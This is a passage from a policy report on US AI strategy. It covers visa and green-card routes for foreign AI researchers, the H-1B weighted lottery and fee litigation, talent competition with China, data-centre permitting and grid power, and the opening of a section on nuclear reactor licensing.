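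Trump has since revoked both texts, and NSPM-11 has no visa provision. In it, the White House tells agencies to use special hiring and pay authorities and gives the government's personnel office 120 days to start setting up an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve untested and expects problems with security clearances, intellectual-property conflicts and competition from private-sector pay. Clearances normally go only to citizens. The reserve may help the Pentagon use AI, but it does nothing for the foreign researchers in American laboratories and graduate schools.

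### From a student visa to a green card

A student from Bangalore who wins a place on a machine learning PhD programme at an American university first needs an F-1 student visa. To get it, she must convince a consular officer that she intends to go home afterwards. Officers refused about 41% of F-1 applications in the year to September 2024, though funded doctoral students are presumably refused less often.

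After graduation, a foreign student with a US science or engineering degree can work for a year under Optional Practical Training, then for two more years under an extension. In the meantime, her employer can enter her in the annual lottery for an H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. If she is selected, the employer files a petition in the spring and she can start working on the visa in October. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that decides these cases, approves about 97% of new H-1B petitions. The visa lasts three years, and she can normally renew it once. If she loses her job, she usually has 60 days to find another sponsor.

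The O-1A visa, for people of extraordinary ability in science or business, has no lottery. Applicants normally have to meet three of eight criteria, which include prizes, published work, judging the work of others and high pay. A machine-learning PhD with well-cited papers and an offer from a large laboratory has a good chance of qualifying. USCIS approves more than 90% of O-1A petitions and, for an extra fee of about $3,000, will decide a petition within 15 working days. The approval rate overstates an average graduate's chances, because lawyers mostly file for people they expect to succeed.

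Both visas are temporary. For permanent residence, known as a green card, she has two routes that need no employer:

- **EB-1A** is for extraordinary ability and demands more than the O-1A. USCIS approved roughly two-thirds of petitions in mid-2025.
- **The national interest waiver** belongs to a lower category, EB-2. She must show that her work has national importance, that she is well placed to advance it, and that the country gains by excusing her from the usual job offer and test of the labour market. USCIS approved about 80% of these petitions in fiscal 2023 but only around half by mid-2025.

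An employer can also sponsor her for an ordinary EB-2 green card, but the paperwork commonly takes about two years before she can apply for the card.

Approval only secures a place in a queue. Congress allows about 140,000 employment-based green cards a year, including those for spouses and children, and ordinarily limits each country to 7% of them, or about 9,800. In January 2026 the State Department had reached people who joined the queue on these dates:

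| Category | India | China | Most other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB-1 | Early 2023 | Early 2023 | No queue |
| EB-2, including national interest waivers | Mid-2013 | September 2021 | April 2024 |

An Indian researcher at the front of the EB-2 queue had therefore waited more than 12 years, and anyone who joins now will wait much longer because the queue has grown. She can keep renewing her H-1B while she waits, but she can't easily start a company because her right to stay depends on an employer. A French classmate with the same publication record could have an EB-1 green card within about a year. The waiver was Biden's favoured route for AI experts, but it puts Indians in the longest queue, and only Congress can change that.

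### The H-1B lottery and its odds

Congress allows 65,000 new H-1Bs a year and another 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities and non-profit research bodies are exempt from this cap, so our graduate could take a university post without entering the lottery. Until 2026 everyone in the lottery had the same chance. Under DHS's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), the number of entries each person gets now depends on the salary offered. The Labor Department publishes four wage levels for each occupation and area. A salary at Level I gets one entry and a salary at Level IV, which starts at about the 67th percentile, gets four.

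The first weighted lottery, in March 2026, covered fiscal year 2027. Immi-USA's *H-1B Visa Lottery 2026-27 Chances* reports that registrations fell to 211,600. The year before there had been 343,981, of which USCIS selected 120,141, according to MyCasesHub's *FY2027 Lottery Odds*. As of July USCIS had not published the new selection rate, though it had enough petitions to fill the cap without a second round, the law firm Ogletree notes. Lawfully's *H-1B Lottery Analysis* projected 95,000 to 115,000 selections, more than the 85,000 places because some winners never file. At 105,000, the average chance was:

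105,000 ÷ 211,600 ≈ 50%

To split this average by wage level, let *f* be the chance that the draw reaches any one entry before it stops. A person with *k* entries then wins with probability:

p = 1 − (1 − f)^k

The result depends on how many people register at each level. If 28% register at Level I, 36% at Level II, 18% at Level III and 18% at Level IV, an average selection chance of 50% requires *f* to be about 0.28. The table compares the results with DHS's projections, as given in Brown Immigration Law's *Final Rule Imposing Weighted Selection Process for H-1B Lottery*, and with the outcomes for clients of one firm, Manifest Law.

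| Wage level | Entries | DHS projection | Calculated for 211,600 registrations | Manifest Law's clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 15% | 28% | 25% |
| II | 2 | 31% | 48% | 50% |
| III | 3 | 46% | 63% | 69% |
| IV | 4 | 61% | 73% | 65% |

DHS's figures are lower because it assumed as many registrations as in earlier years. The calculated range would be 25% to 68% with 95,000 selections and 32% to 78% with 115,000. Holders of advanced American degrees do better than the table indicates because they get a second draw for the extra 20,000 places. Level III did better than Level IV among one firm's clients, probably because the sample is small.

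Three years of work after graduation usually allow three attempts at the lottery. If we ignore the second draw, our graduate's chance of winning at least once would be about 63% at Level I, 86% at Level II and 98% at Level IV. In the old lottery, with odds of about 30% a year, the chance was 66% at every level.

Large AI laboratories pay well above Level IV, so the new lottery helps them. It hurts start-ups that pay partly in shares, because only the salary counts. Wage levels are also a crude measure of skill because they compare people only within one occupation and area. A senior technician in a cheap city can get more entries than a better-paid machine-learning engineer in San Francisco. Employers can exploit this by describing the same job differently. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *How Strategic Reclassification Can Undercut the New H-1B Lottery Design* (2026) estimates that such relabelling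 would cut the expected rise in winners' pay from 10% to 5.8%.

### The $100,000 fee

On 19 September 2025 Trump restricted the entry of new H-1B workers for a year unless their employers paid $100,000 for each one (White House, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, 2025). A month later USCIS explained that the fee applied only to people outside the country. An employer would not have owed it for our graduate, but even a university would have owed it for a researcher hired directly from Bangalore.

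Courts have disagreed about whether the fee is legal (American Institute of Physics, *Visa and immigration policy*). In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it under the president's broad power to restrict entry. In June 2026 Judge Leo Sorokin of Massachusetts sided with a group of states, ruling that the fee was an unlawful tax. He briefly suspended his ruling so the government could go to the appeals court, which refused to restore the fee while it considered the case (Klasko Law (2026)).

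Trump extended the restriction on 18 September 2026, and The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026) gives the new end date as 21 September 2027. On 30 September 2026, a judge in another case issued a preliminary injunction because the government had not followed proper procedure, and DHS then suspended collection. As of late November 2026, the extension was still formally in place, but no employer had to pay the fee.

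DHS is also trying to impose a similar fee by regulation. In August 2026 it proposed to charge $103,265 for every H-1B petition under the cap, including those for people already in the country. DHS's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) calculates the fee by dividing $8.78 billion in immigration-system costs by 85,000 petitions. If courts revive the older fee, an employer hiring from abroad could owe both, for a total of $203,265. The new fee would not apply to universities or to petitions to extend a worker's stay (Brown University's *DHS Proposed Rule* (2026)).

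The law lets DHS set fees that recover the full cost of processing immigration cases. AIP expects lawsuits, because DHS has never read this as permission to charge one group of applicants for the work of several other departments. The proposal would also change who gets visas far more than the weighted lottery does. Spread over a three-year visa, the fee would be about $34,000 a year. That is minor for a laboratory paying a researcher $500,000, but it would add 29% to a start-up's $120,000 salary. Our graduate could avoid the fee with an O-1A, if she can wait until her record is strong enough to qualify.

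### Who comes, who stays and who leaves

H-1B registrations fell 38% in 2026. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) lists several reasons for the decline since the peak of more than 780,000, including a higher registration fee and a rule that ended the advantage of entering one person many times. Both changes were already in force in 2025, so they cannot explain the latest drop. The remaining explanations are the $100,000 fee, the lower odds for junior jobs and a weaker market for programmers, but nobody has separated their effects. Adams and Reese expect employers to turn to foreign graduates already in the country, who were exempt from the $100,000 fee. Companies would then depend even more on universities to bring people in.

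The number of new foreign students at US universities fell by 17% in autumn 2025, and total foreign graduate enrolment fell by 12%, according to the Institute of International Education. Nearly all the institutions that reported a decline blamed visa problems. The suspension of visa interviews that spring and the new checks on applicants' social media are more likely causes than the H-1B fee, which Trump announced after those students had made their decisions. By November 2025, the Common App, a shared system for undergraduate applications, had 9% fewer foreign applicants for the following year, and 14% fewer from India. Undergraduates matter less to AI research than doctoral students do, but some of them become doctoral students.

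Most foreign researchers who have already settled in the United States stay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that about 77% of foreigners who earned American science and engineering doctorates between 2000 and 2015 were still in the country in early 2017, including about 90% of those from China. The Carnegie Endowment traced 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did in 2025. But in a survey of Chinese-American scientists published in 2023, 61% had thought about leaving. Thinking about leaving is much easier than moving a family and a laboratory, so the record of actual moves is better evidence of whether they will stay.

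Still, a few people who know how a frontier laboratory organises its training runs may help a Chinese company more than dozens of recent graduates. Wu Yonghui, a senior Google researcher, left in 2025 to lead ByteDance's AI research, and Yao Shunyu of OpenAI became Tencent's chief AI scientist that December.

China also needs returnees less than it did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied about 200 researchers credited on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution, most of those for a single year. MacroPolo also found that between 2019 and 2022 the share of leading researchers working in China rose from 11% to 28%, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. The United States can no longer count on training most of China's best researchers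 and then keeping them, and closing its universities to them would do little to stop a company like DeepSeek.

### What rival countries offer

China's Qiming programme, which succeeded the Thousand Talents Plan, offered recruits signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000), Reuters reported in 2023. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa, which lets young foreign scientists and engineers apply without a sponsoring employer. Many Chinese objected online that Chinese graduates could not find jobs. The bonuses are probably more useful than the visa because they target Chinese researchers abroad who already speak the language.

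Canada has had clearer success. In July 2023 it offered work permits to holders of American H-1B visas, and all 10,000 places were taken within two days. Its 2025 budget added C$1.7 billion to recruit more than a thousand researchers. The European Union set aside €500 million for its "Choose Europe" scheme, and Britain set aside £54 million for a talent fund. These measures can't compete with the pay at leading American AI companies, but they compete better for academics and for engineers tired of waiting for a green card.

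Britta Glennon, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, found that when H-1B limits kept American multinationals from hiring foreign workers, they expanded their offices abroad instead, mainly in Canada, India and China. The most international companies hired about 0.9 people abroad for each visa they lost. If the goal is to keep AI expertise in the United States, moving a job abroad is worse than leaving it empty, at least when the job goes to China.

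### Espionage and technology transfer

Linwei Ding, a Chinese engineer at Google, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work, and Beijing can pressure relatives still in China. Biden's memorandum listed insider threats and research collaborations among the methods foreign states use to obtain American technology.

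Looking for such spies by nationality has worked poorly. The Justice Department's China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases and more than 150 defendants, about a quarter of whom had been convicted by late 2021. Many cases against academics concerned undeclared Chinese funding, and several collapsed. Screening at the border also has limits. Ding joined Google in 2019 and began copying files in 2022, so a consular officer would have had nothing to find. Google could have caught him by monitoring what he copied, and such monitoring works on employees of any nationality.

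Legal transfer is harder to prevent, because a researcher can take years of experience home without breaking any law. As a rough estimate from Carnegie's figures, keeping out all 100 researchers in the study would have denied China the experience of at most 13 people. The United States would also have lost the other 87, many of whom would have worked in China. Exclusion makes sense only if the few who leave do more for China than all the others do for the United States. That could be true of people with access to a laboratory's most valuable secrets, but hardly of all students of one nationality.

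Current vetting is meant to be more selective. A 2020 presidential proclamation, which Biden kept, bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion", its policy of using civilian technology for the armed forces. Consulates can ask Washington for a security advisory opinion on applicants in sensitive fields, which may delay a visa by weeks or months. In December 2025 the State Department extended its social-media checks to H-1B applicants, and consulates in India postponed many appointments by months. Lawyers for Google and Apple warned some employees not to leave the United States in case they could not return.

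The administration has also sent mixed signals about whether it wants Chinese students. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students who had Communist Party ties or studied in critical fields. Three months later Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

The deemed-export rule limits what controlled technology an employer may share with a foreign researcher in the United States without a licence. When an employer petitions for an H-1B or O-1A visa, it must certify whether it needs an export licence for that worker. The rule exempts green-card holders and research intended for publication, which covers most university work.

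The deemed-export rule has a limited effect on AI. In October 2023 BIS exempted deemed exports from the licence requirement it had created for AI-chip technology, although older controls still cover some chip designs and manufacturing know-how. Most methods for training AI models are not on any control list. A Chinese researcher at an American laboratory can usually learn them without a licence, so the laboratory has to protect them through its own access limits and trade-secret law. A narrow control on the few most valuable methods would address espionage more directly than a visa fee, but BIS would have to define those methods precisely in a field that changes every few months.

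### Wages and domestic training

Trump's main argument for restriction concerns American workers. He signed an executive order on the same day he extended the fee. *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination* (Trump, 2026) says H-1B workers earn $9,000 to $20,000 less than comparable Americans in industries that rely on them. It also says technology employers laid off between 800,000 and 1.3 million Americans from 2022 to 2026 while requesting hundreds of thousands of H-1Bs. *Trump orders scrutiny of H-1B employers* (Mullick, 2026) reports that the order calls for closer scrutiny of employers that lay off or plan to lay off similar American workers.

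The layoff figures do not show replacement, because they combine firms and jobs that may be unrelated. The complaint about outsourcing companies is better supported. Trump counts over 25,000 lottery registrations from the six largest of them for fiscal 2026, about 7% of the total. These firms mostly supply routine programming and support, and each place they win is unavailable to AI companies.

The old H-1B lottery gave economists a natural experiment because it chose at random which companies got workers. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen compared winning and losing companies from 2005 and 2006 and found that H-1B workers substantially crowded out other employees. They also found some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits, but no clear rise in patents. Parag Mahajan and colleagues studied the 2007 lottery with census data and found that winning companies grew without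 employing fewer Americans. Both studies cover ordinary H-1B employers, so they provide little evidence about a laboratory hiring one of a few hundred people able to run a frontier training project.

Trump also argues that cheap foreign labour discourages Americans from scientific careers. This is plausible for programming jobs with stagnant pay, but less so for AI research, where pay has risen enormously while foreigners remained the majority of graduate students. Training more Americans would reduce dependence on foreign researchers over time, but a student who starts university in 2026 will not finish a doctorate until about 2035. In the years when both administrations expect AI to be decisive, the supply of researchers depends mostly on people who are already trained, and on whether the foreigners among them can get visas.

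## Getting data centres sited, permitted and connected to power

American companies can buy far more AI chips than their Chinese rivals, but they are running short of sites with enough power to run them. A developer in the United States can build a data centre in about two years, but may then wait even longer for a grid connection. Since January 2025 the federal government has tried to speed up the process, mostly by easing federal permitting, which is seldom the slowest step.

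### Why electricity became a security question

American data centres used 192 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 4.7% of the country's electricity, according to the *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The team, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, multiplied expected server shipments by the power each server draws, then added cooling. It expects data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity, with a range of 521 to 843 TWh. When the team varied its assumptions one at a time, the power that AI servers use when idle or answering questions had the largest effect, raising the data-centre total by a fifth.

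Other forecasts differ because nobody knows how many planned projects companies will finish. *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026), from the electricity research institute EPRI, forecasts that data centres will use 9% to 17% of US electricity in 2030. The low figure assumes that developers complete most projects under construction but only a quarter of those in advanced planning. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, counted 47 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and expects 118 GW in 2030, Utility Dive reports. A second BloombergNEF forecast, based on deliveries of AI chips, is 42 GW higher.

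China added 543 GW of generating capacity in 2025, including 315 GW of solar (The Star, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025, data shows*, 2026). The United States added 53 GW (EIA, *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high*, 2026). The ten-to-one ratio overstates the difference in how much electricity the new capacity can produce, because Chinese solar panels produce on average about an eighth of their rated output. But China added about 93 GW of coal and gas plants alone (Free Malaysia Today, *China added record wind and solar power in 2025*, 2026), more than all the capacity the United States added. At the end of October 2026, China had 4,160 GW of capacity, about 410 GW (10.9%) more than a year earlier (Xinhua, *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦*, 2026).

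Electricity isn't holding Chinese AI back. If all of the roughly 880,000 American chips that BIS approved for China were H200s, they would need about 1.4 GW, about as much generating capacity as China added on an average day in 2025. American companies have the chips but may not have enough power to run them all at home. If they build abroad instead, Washington has less control over the hardware and the model weights. Biden's January 2025 order, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), gave this as a reason to act and warned against depending on other countries' infrastructure.

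### What one gigawatt can run

A large AI campus now needs about one gigawatt, enough for some 750,000 homes by the rule of thumb in ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026). If it runs at 80% of that on average, its yearly use is:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.8 ≈ 7 TWh

That is nearly 4% of the electricity all American data centres used in 2024. Many data centres draw much less power than their connection allows, because operators keep spare capacity for breakdowns and maintenance. Smith and colleagues put average use at around 50% of the connection's capacity.

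A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 140 kilowatts, or 1.94 per chip. Cooling and other equipment add perhaps a fifth, which makes 2.33 kilowatts:

1,000,000 kW ÷ 2.33 kW ≈ 430,000 chips

Racks of the newer Rubin chips draw more power, perhaps 200 kilowatts each, so the same campus could run only about 300,000 of these chips, though each chip is much faster.

### The steps and how long they take

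Suppose a company wants to build this campus on farmland in Ohio. The times below are rough, and several steps can run at once.

| Step | Who decides | Usual time | Federal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Landowner, or the agency that leases federal land | 3 to 12 months on private land | Only on federal land |
| Environmental review | The federal agency giving land, money or a permit | Often none on private land; up to a year for a short assessment, two years or more for a full statement | Yes |
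| Air permit | Usually a state agency | 3 to 12 months for backup generators, 12 to 18 for a large gas plant | Federal law, state decision |
| Grid connection | Utility and regional grid operator | 2 to 4 years, up to 7 in northern Virginia | Partly |
| Generation | Utility, or the developer | 2 to 5 years for solar, 4 to 7 for a new gas plant | Partly |
| Local approval | County or city | 6 to 18 months, or a refusal | No |

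A company planning a data-centre campus first looks for several hundred acres near a high-voltage line. The National Environmental Policy Act requires a review only when a federal agency takes a major action, so a private site may not need one unless, for example, the builders need a federal permit to fill wetlands. An air permit is harder to avoid, because even a campus that takes all its power from the grid needs hundreds of diesel generators for blackouts.

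The utility's engineers model whether the grid could carry the extra gigawatt on the hottest and coldest days if a line or transformer failed. They then list the upgrades the company must wait for. The region also needs enough power plants, and new plants must wait in their own queue to connect. Meanwhile, the county holds hearings on rezoning the land, and residents in many places can force a vote.

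If securing a site takes six months and connecting it to the grid takes another four years, the campus gets power after four and a half years. Cutting a year from the air permit would not bring that date forward. A faster permit would help a company that had already secured gas turbines to generate its own power, because the permit would then be holding up construction.

### What the federal measures shorten

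Biden signed the January 2025 order six days before he left office. It required the Defense and Energy departments to each find at least three federal sites and choose developers by the end of June. The target was for construction to start by January 2026 and for the data centres to run at full capacity by the end of 2027. The order would have shortened the search for land and the federal review.

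In return, developers had to buy enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, pay all costs, follow security standards for model weights and let the AI Safety Institute study their models. Biden promised in his *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order on Advancing U.S. Leadership* (2025) that the plan would not impose "any new costs on American families". Matching a gigawatt with clean power every hour by 2027 would have been very hard, because solar needs many hours of storage and new reactors take far longer to build. The security conditions were more practical, since the government could refuse to lease the land to anyone who rejected them.

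Trump revoked the order in July 2025. His replacement, the Federal Register's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), covers AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the power lines, gas turbines and chip factories that serve them. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), officials complained that Biden's version carried "pages of DEI and climate requirements". Trump's order has no equivalent of the clean-power rule, the security standards or the model testing. It tries to save time in these ways:

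- **Environmental review.** Agencies create "categorical exclusions", which let them skip an assessment for types of project that normally do little harm. They also presume that federal funding of less than half a project's cost does not trigger a review.
- **Timetables.** A federal permitting council can publish a schedule for each project under a 2015 law known as FAST-41. This puts pressure on slow agencies but grants no permit.
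- **Air and water.** The Environmental Protection Agency rewrites rules that delay projects, on private land too. The Army considers a standard permit for work in wetlands and rivers.
- **Wildlife.** Agencies consult once on common construction work over the next ten years instead of project by project.
- **Land.** The Interior, Energy and Defense departments offer sites, and the environmental agency identifies polluted industrial land for reuse.

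The order does little about the grid, because the president cannot require a utility to connect a customer. He also cannot overrule a county's zoning.

The Department of Energy listed 16 possible data-centre sites in April 2025 and chose four in July: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It asked companies for proposals for three of them in September (Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025)) and for Paducah in November. The sites have land, water and power lines left over from nuclear weapons work. But choosing a developer for Paducah and Savannah River took until July 2026, longer than many companies need to find private land.

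Emergency orders preserve generation that new customers might use, though they don't shorten any of the steps. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the energy secretary can make a power plant run for up to 90 days at a time. In May 2025 Chris Wright issued such an order for the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before its owner planned to close it, and then kept renewing it. The owner put the net cost through September 2025 at $80 million, which electricity customers in the region have to cover. Michigan and environmental groups went to court, arguing that a closure planned years ahead is not an emergency. The government replies that closing plants while demand is rising creates an emergency. Keeping an old plant open is faster than building a new one, but Campbell's 1.4 GW would barely supply one large data-centre campus.

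The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) could do more about the slowest step. It regulates long-distance transmission and wholesale power, while states regulate sales to final customers. In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC to set national rules for connecting large electricity users. On 18 June 2026 FERC instead ordered the regional grid operators to justify or fix their own rules. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) describes the order as less than the administration wanted but a "short leash" for the operators. The Department of Energy (2026) still applauded the order. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) reports that Commissioner David LaCerte warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed.

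The grid operators responded on 16 November. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois and has more data centres than any other region, proposed to study new customers and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland's *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (2026)). At present, a power plant and the data centre it would serve can wait in separate queues. A joint study could in theory save years, but PJM would still have to build any lines found to be necessary.

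### What companies have built

Data-centre construction is running ahead of some forecasts. BloombergNEF's count of capacity at the end of 2025 was 16% higher than it had predicted, with about 16 GW in PJM's region and 8.9 GW in Texas. S&P Global estimates that the grid supplied 64.4 GW to data centres, including cryptocurrency mining, up 25% in a year. BloombergNEF is tracking more than 70 projects of at least a gigawatt. Meta is building a data centre of that size, Prometheus, in New Albany, Ohio.

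American grids have never connected more than 7.1 GW of data-centre capacity in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *BNEF nearly doubles its US data center power forecast to 194GW* (2026). Growing from 47 GW to 118 GW in five years requires 14.2 GW a year, twice the record. BloombergNEF calculates that at the record pace the country would be 19 GW short by 2035, even with on-site gas plants.

No data centre is running yet at the sites the Energy Department picked in 2025. At Paducah, the investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8 GW campus, and NextEra plans 2 GW of gas generation and up to 2.6 GW of batteries. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) gives a completion date of 2031, four years after Biden's target. Kentucky regulators still have to approve the power contract. At Savannah River, the contractor Amentum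 has won only the right to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data centre with about 2 GW of generation, first from gas and later from reactors (NNSA, 2026). The department announced a similar project at Portsmouth, Ohio, in March 2026.

### Waiting, building gas, cutting use or going abroad

A company that waits for a grid connection usually gets the cheapest and most reliable power, but the delay costs it far more than electricity does. A gigawatt campus holds roughly $30 billion of computing equipment that lasts about five years, so each year of use is worth at least $6 billion. If on-site gas power costs $40 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, the company pays an extra $280 million a year for 7 TWh. The value of starting one year earlier would cover that premium for two decades. The company would not buy the chips before it had power, so its actual loss from waiting is a year's revenue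 and a year's progress against its rivals, which may be worth even more.

Generating power from gas on site has other drawbacks. A campus without a grid connection needs spare turbines for breakdowns, which is one reason the Savannah River plan includes twice as much generating capacity as the data centre will use. The company also has to obtain the turbines, and an air permit is harder to get for a large plant.

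Accepting curtailment looks better for many sites. The grid has to meet demand on the few hottest and coldest days, so it has spare capacity the rest of the time. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that American grids could take 76 GW of new demand without new power plants if those customers cut their yearly use by 0.25% at peak times. That cut equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year. The 76 GW is slightly more than all the growth BloombergNEF expects by 2030. The estimate covers generation but not local lines, which may still be too weak. Operators object that their customers expect constant service, but batteries can cover a few hours, and operators can pause a training run and restart it from a saved copy.

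In the opinion article *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives* (2026), Savalia, an electrical engineer, argues that flexible customers will get power faster. FERC has approved a service for such customers on the central plains grid, according to Utility Dive's *Data Centers and the US Grid*. But in October 2026 FERC rejected most of a plan by the grid operator PJM to curtail power to large customers that do not bring matching new generation, because the plan intruded on state powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*, 2026). Developers can therefore offer to cut their power use, but a grid operator will have trouble forcing them to.

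Building abroad, for instance in the Gulf, can be quicker where one government controls both land and power, but the company needs export licences and has to trust the host government. Building there makes most sense for serving users in that region. A company training a frontier model has a strong case for staying in the United States if it can accept a few hours of reduced power.

### Shortages of turbines and transformers

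GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and a buyer who orders now may wait until about 2030. Some developers use smaller turbines or engines, which arrive sooner but burn more fuel. According to the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, buyers in 2025 waited about two and a half years for large transformers, which every grid connection needs.

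Turbine manufacturers are expanding, though cautiously, because a boom in gas plants around 2000 ended in a collapse of orders. Bank of America analysts think the United States may need more than 230 GW of new generation in five years, and that regulated utilities will add only about 93 GW. The shortfall may be smaller than those figures imply, because independent companies build much of the country's new capacity. According to the EIA, all developers together planned 86 GW for 2026 alone, but half of that is solar and 28% is batteries, which only store power. Faster permits don't increase the supply of turbines, so a federal programme to speed up gas projects may mostly add to manufacturers' backlogs.

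### Who pays for the grid

PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $270 for the next year and $329 for the one after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost for the year beginning in June 2025 to data centres, including ones not yet built. Households pay part of this through their bills, and they can also end up paying for lines to a data centre that never opens.

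The industry replies that large customers can lower everyone's rates by sharing the fixed costs of the grid. Research by Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle supports this, finding that states where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price increases. This works while a region has spare capacity, but once it needs new plants and lines, each new customer can raise the price of power for all the others. PJM seems to have reached that point.

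States have responded with special tariffs. In Ohio, a large new data centre must pay for at least 85% of the power it reserves for up to 12 years, even if it uses less. After regulators approved this in 2025, requests to the utility AEP Ohio fell from 30 GW to 13 GW. Many of the dropped requests had probably been speculative. Under Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, projects are supposed to supply their own power. At Paducah, the developers promise to build more capacity than the campus needs and send the surplus to the grid. A tariff protects households better than a pledge because state regulators can enforce it.

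### Pollution

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre in Memphis in 2024 and ran gas turbines there without air permits, arguing that they were temporary. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35. The county permitted 15 in July 2025, over the objections of people in nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods where the air was already poor. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which worsen asthma. A modern gas plant producing 7 TWh a year would also release about 2.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide annually.

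Developers point out that modern filters remove most nitrogen oxides and that gas is cleaner than coal. These are fair arguments for a permitted plant with good controls, but they don't justify running a plant before applying for a permit. Moving fast can also hurt the industry, as opponents elsewhere now cite the Memphis case.

### The ballot measures of November 2026

On 3 November 2026, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans, three in Ohio, and twelve partial bans, eight in Ohio. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns. *Revolting Against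 Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) adds pollution and links the votes to years of campaigning by Black environmental organisers.

These places are not a fair sample of the country, because measures mostly reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. Developers can also move a project to the next county. Still, the results came from ten states, and Ohio, which has the most bans, is also where Meta is building its Prometheus data centre.

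Supporters reply that data centres bring tax revenue and construction work while adding few children to schools and little traffic to roads. Permanent jobs are a weaker argument, since the Energy Department expects 600 at Paducah from an investment of more than $100 billion, or about one for every $167 million. A county has more reason to approve a data centre if the company pays for the grid upgrades and limits noise and water use, and if residents share in the tax revenue.

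Washington can bypass some local votes by putting data centres on federal land, but only for a small share of the expected growth. The Paducah and Savannah River sites would together add 2.8 GW, about 4% of the growth BloombergNEF expects by 2030, and Paducah will not be complete until 2031. Most of the rest will have to be built where counties can block it.

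## Licensing nuclear reactors for AI and defence

Nuclear plants supply almost a fifth of American electricity, and both Biden and Trump wanted more of them, partly to power AI. New reactors will supply little power before the 2030s. Trump has concentrated on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, but licensing causes only part of the delay.

### Why AI policy turned to nuclear power

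A reactor usually runs day and night for more than 90% of the hours in a year. A large 1.1 GW reactor produces about 9 TWh a year, more than the 7 TWh a gigawatt data-centre campus uses. It also emits almost no carbon dioxide while running, which matters to Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta because they have promised to cut their emissions. But it shuts down for about a month every 18 to 24 months to refuel, so the campus still needs the grid or a second reactor.

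Trump's main argument is military. In his executive order *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), he wrote that AI computing at bases and national laboratories needs power "that cannot be disrupted by external threats or grid failures". A small reactor inside a base can run for years on one load of fuel, whereas diesel generators need constant deliveries.

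Reactors are slow to build, even if both arguments are right. The Energy Department hopes to get 5 GW from upgrades to running plants by 2029, and companies plan to reopen three closed plants with about 2.25 GW between them. If all of this succeeded, it would provide about a tenth of the 71 GW that BloombergNEF expects data centres to add by 2030.

### Four routes to more nuclear power

| Route | Who approves it | Time to first power | Typical size |
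|---|---|---|---|
| Reopen a closed plant | NRC | 3 to 4 years | 600 to 835 MW |
| Upgrade a running plant | NRC | 2 to 5 years | A few percent of its output, at most about 20% |
| Build a new commercial reactor | NRC | 7 years or more for a new design | 80 to 1,100 MW |
| Build under federal authority | Energy Department or Army | 2027 at the earliest | 10 MW or less so far |

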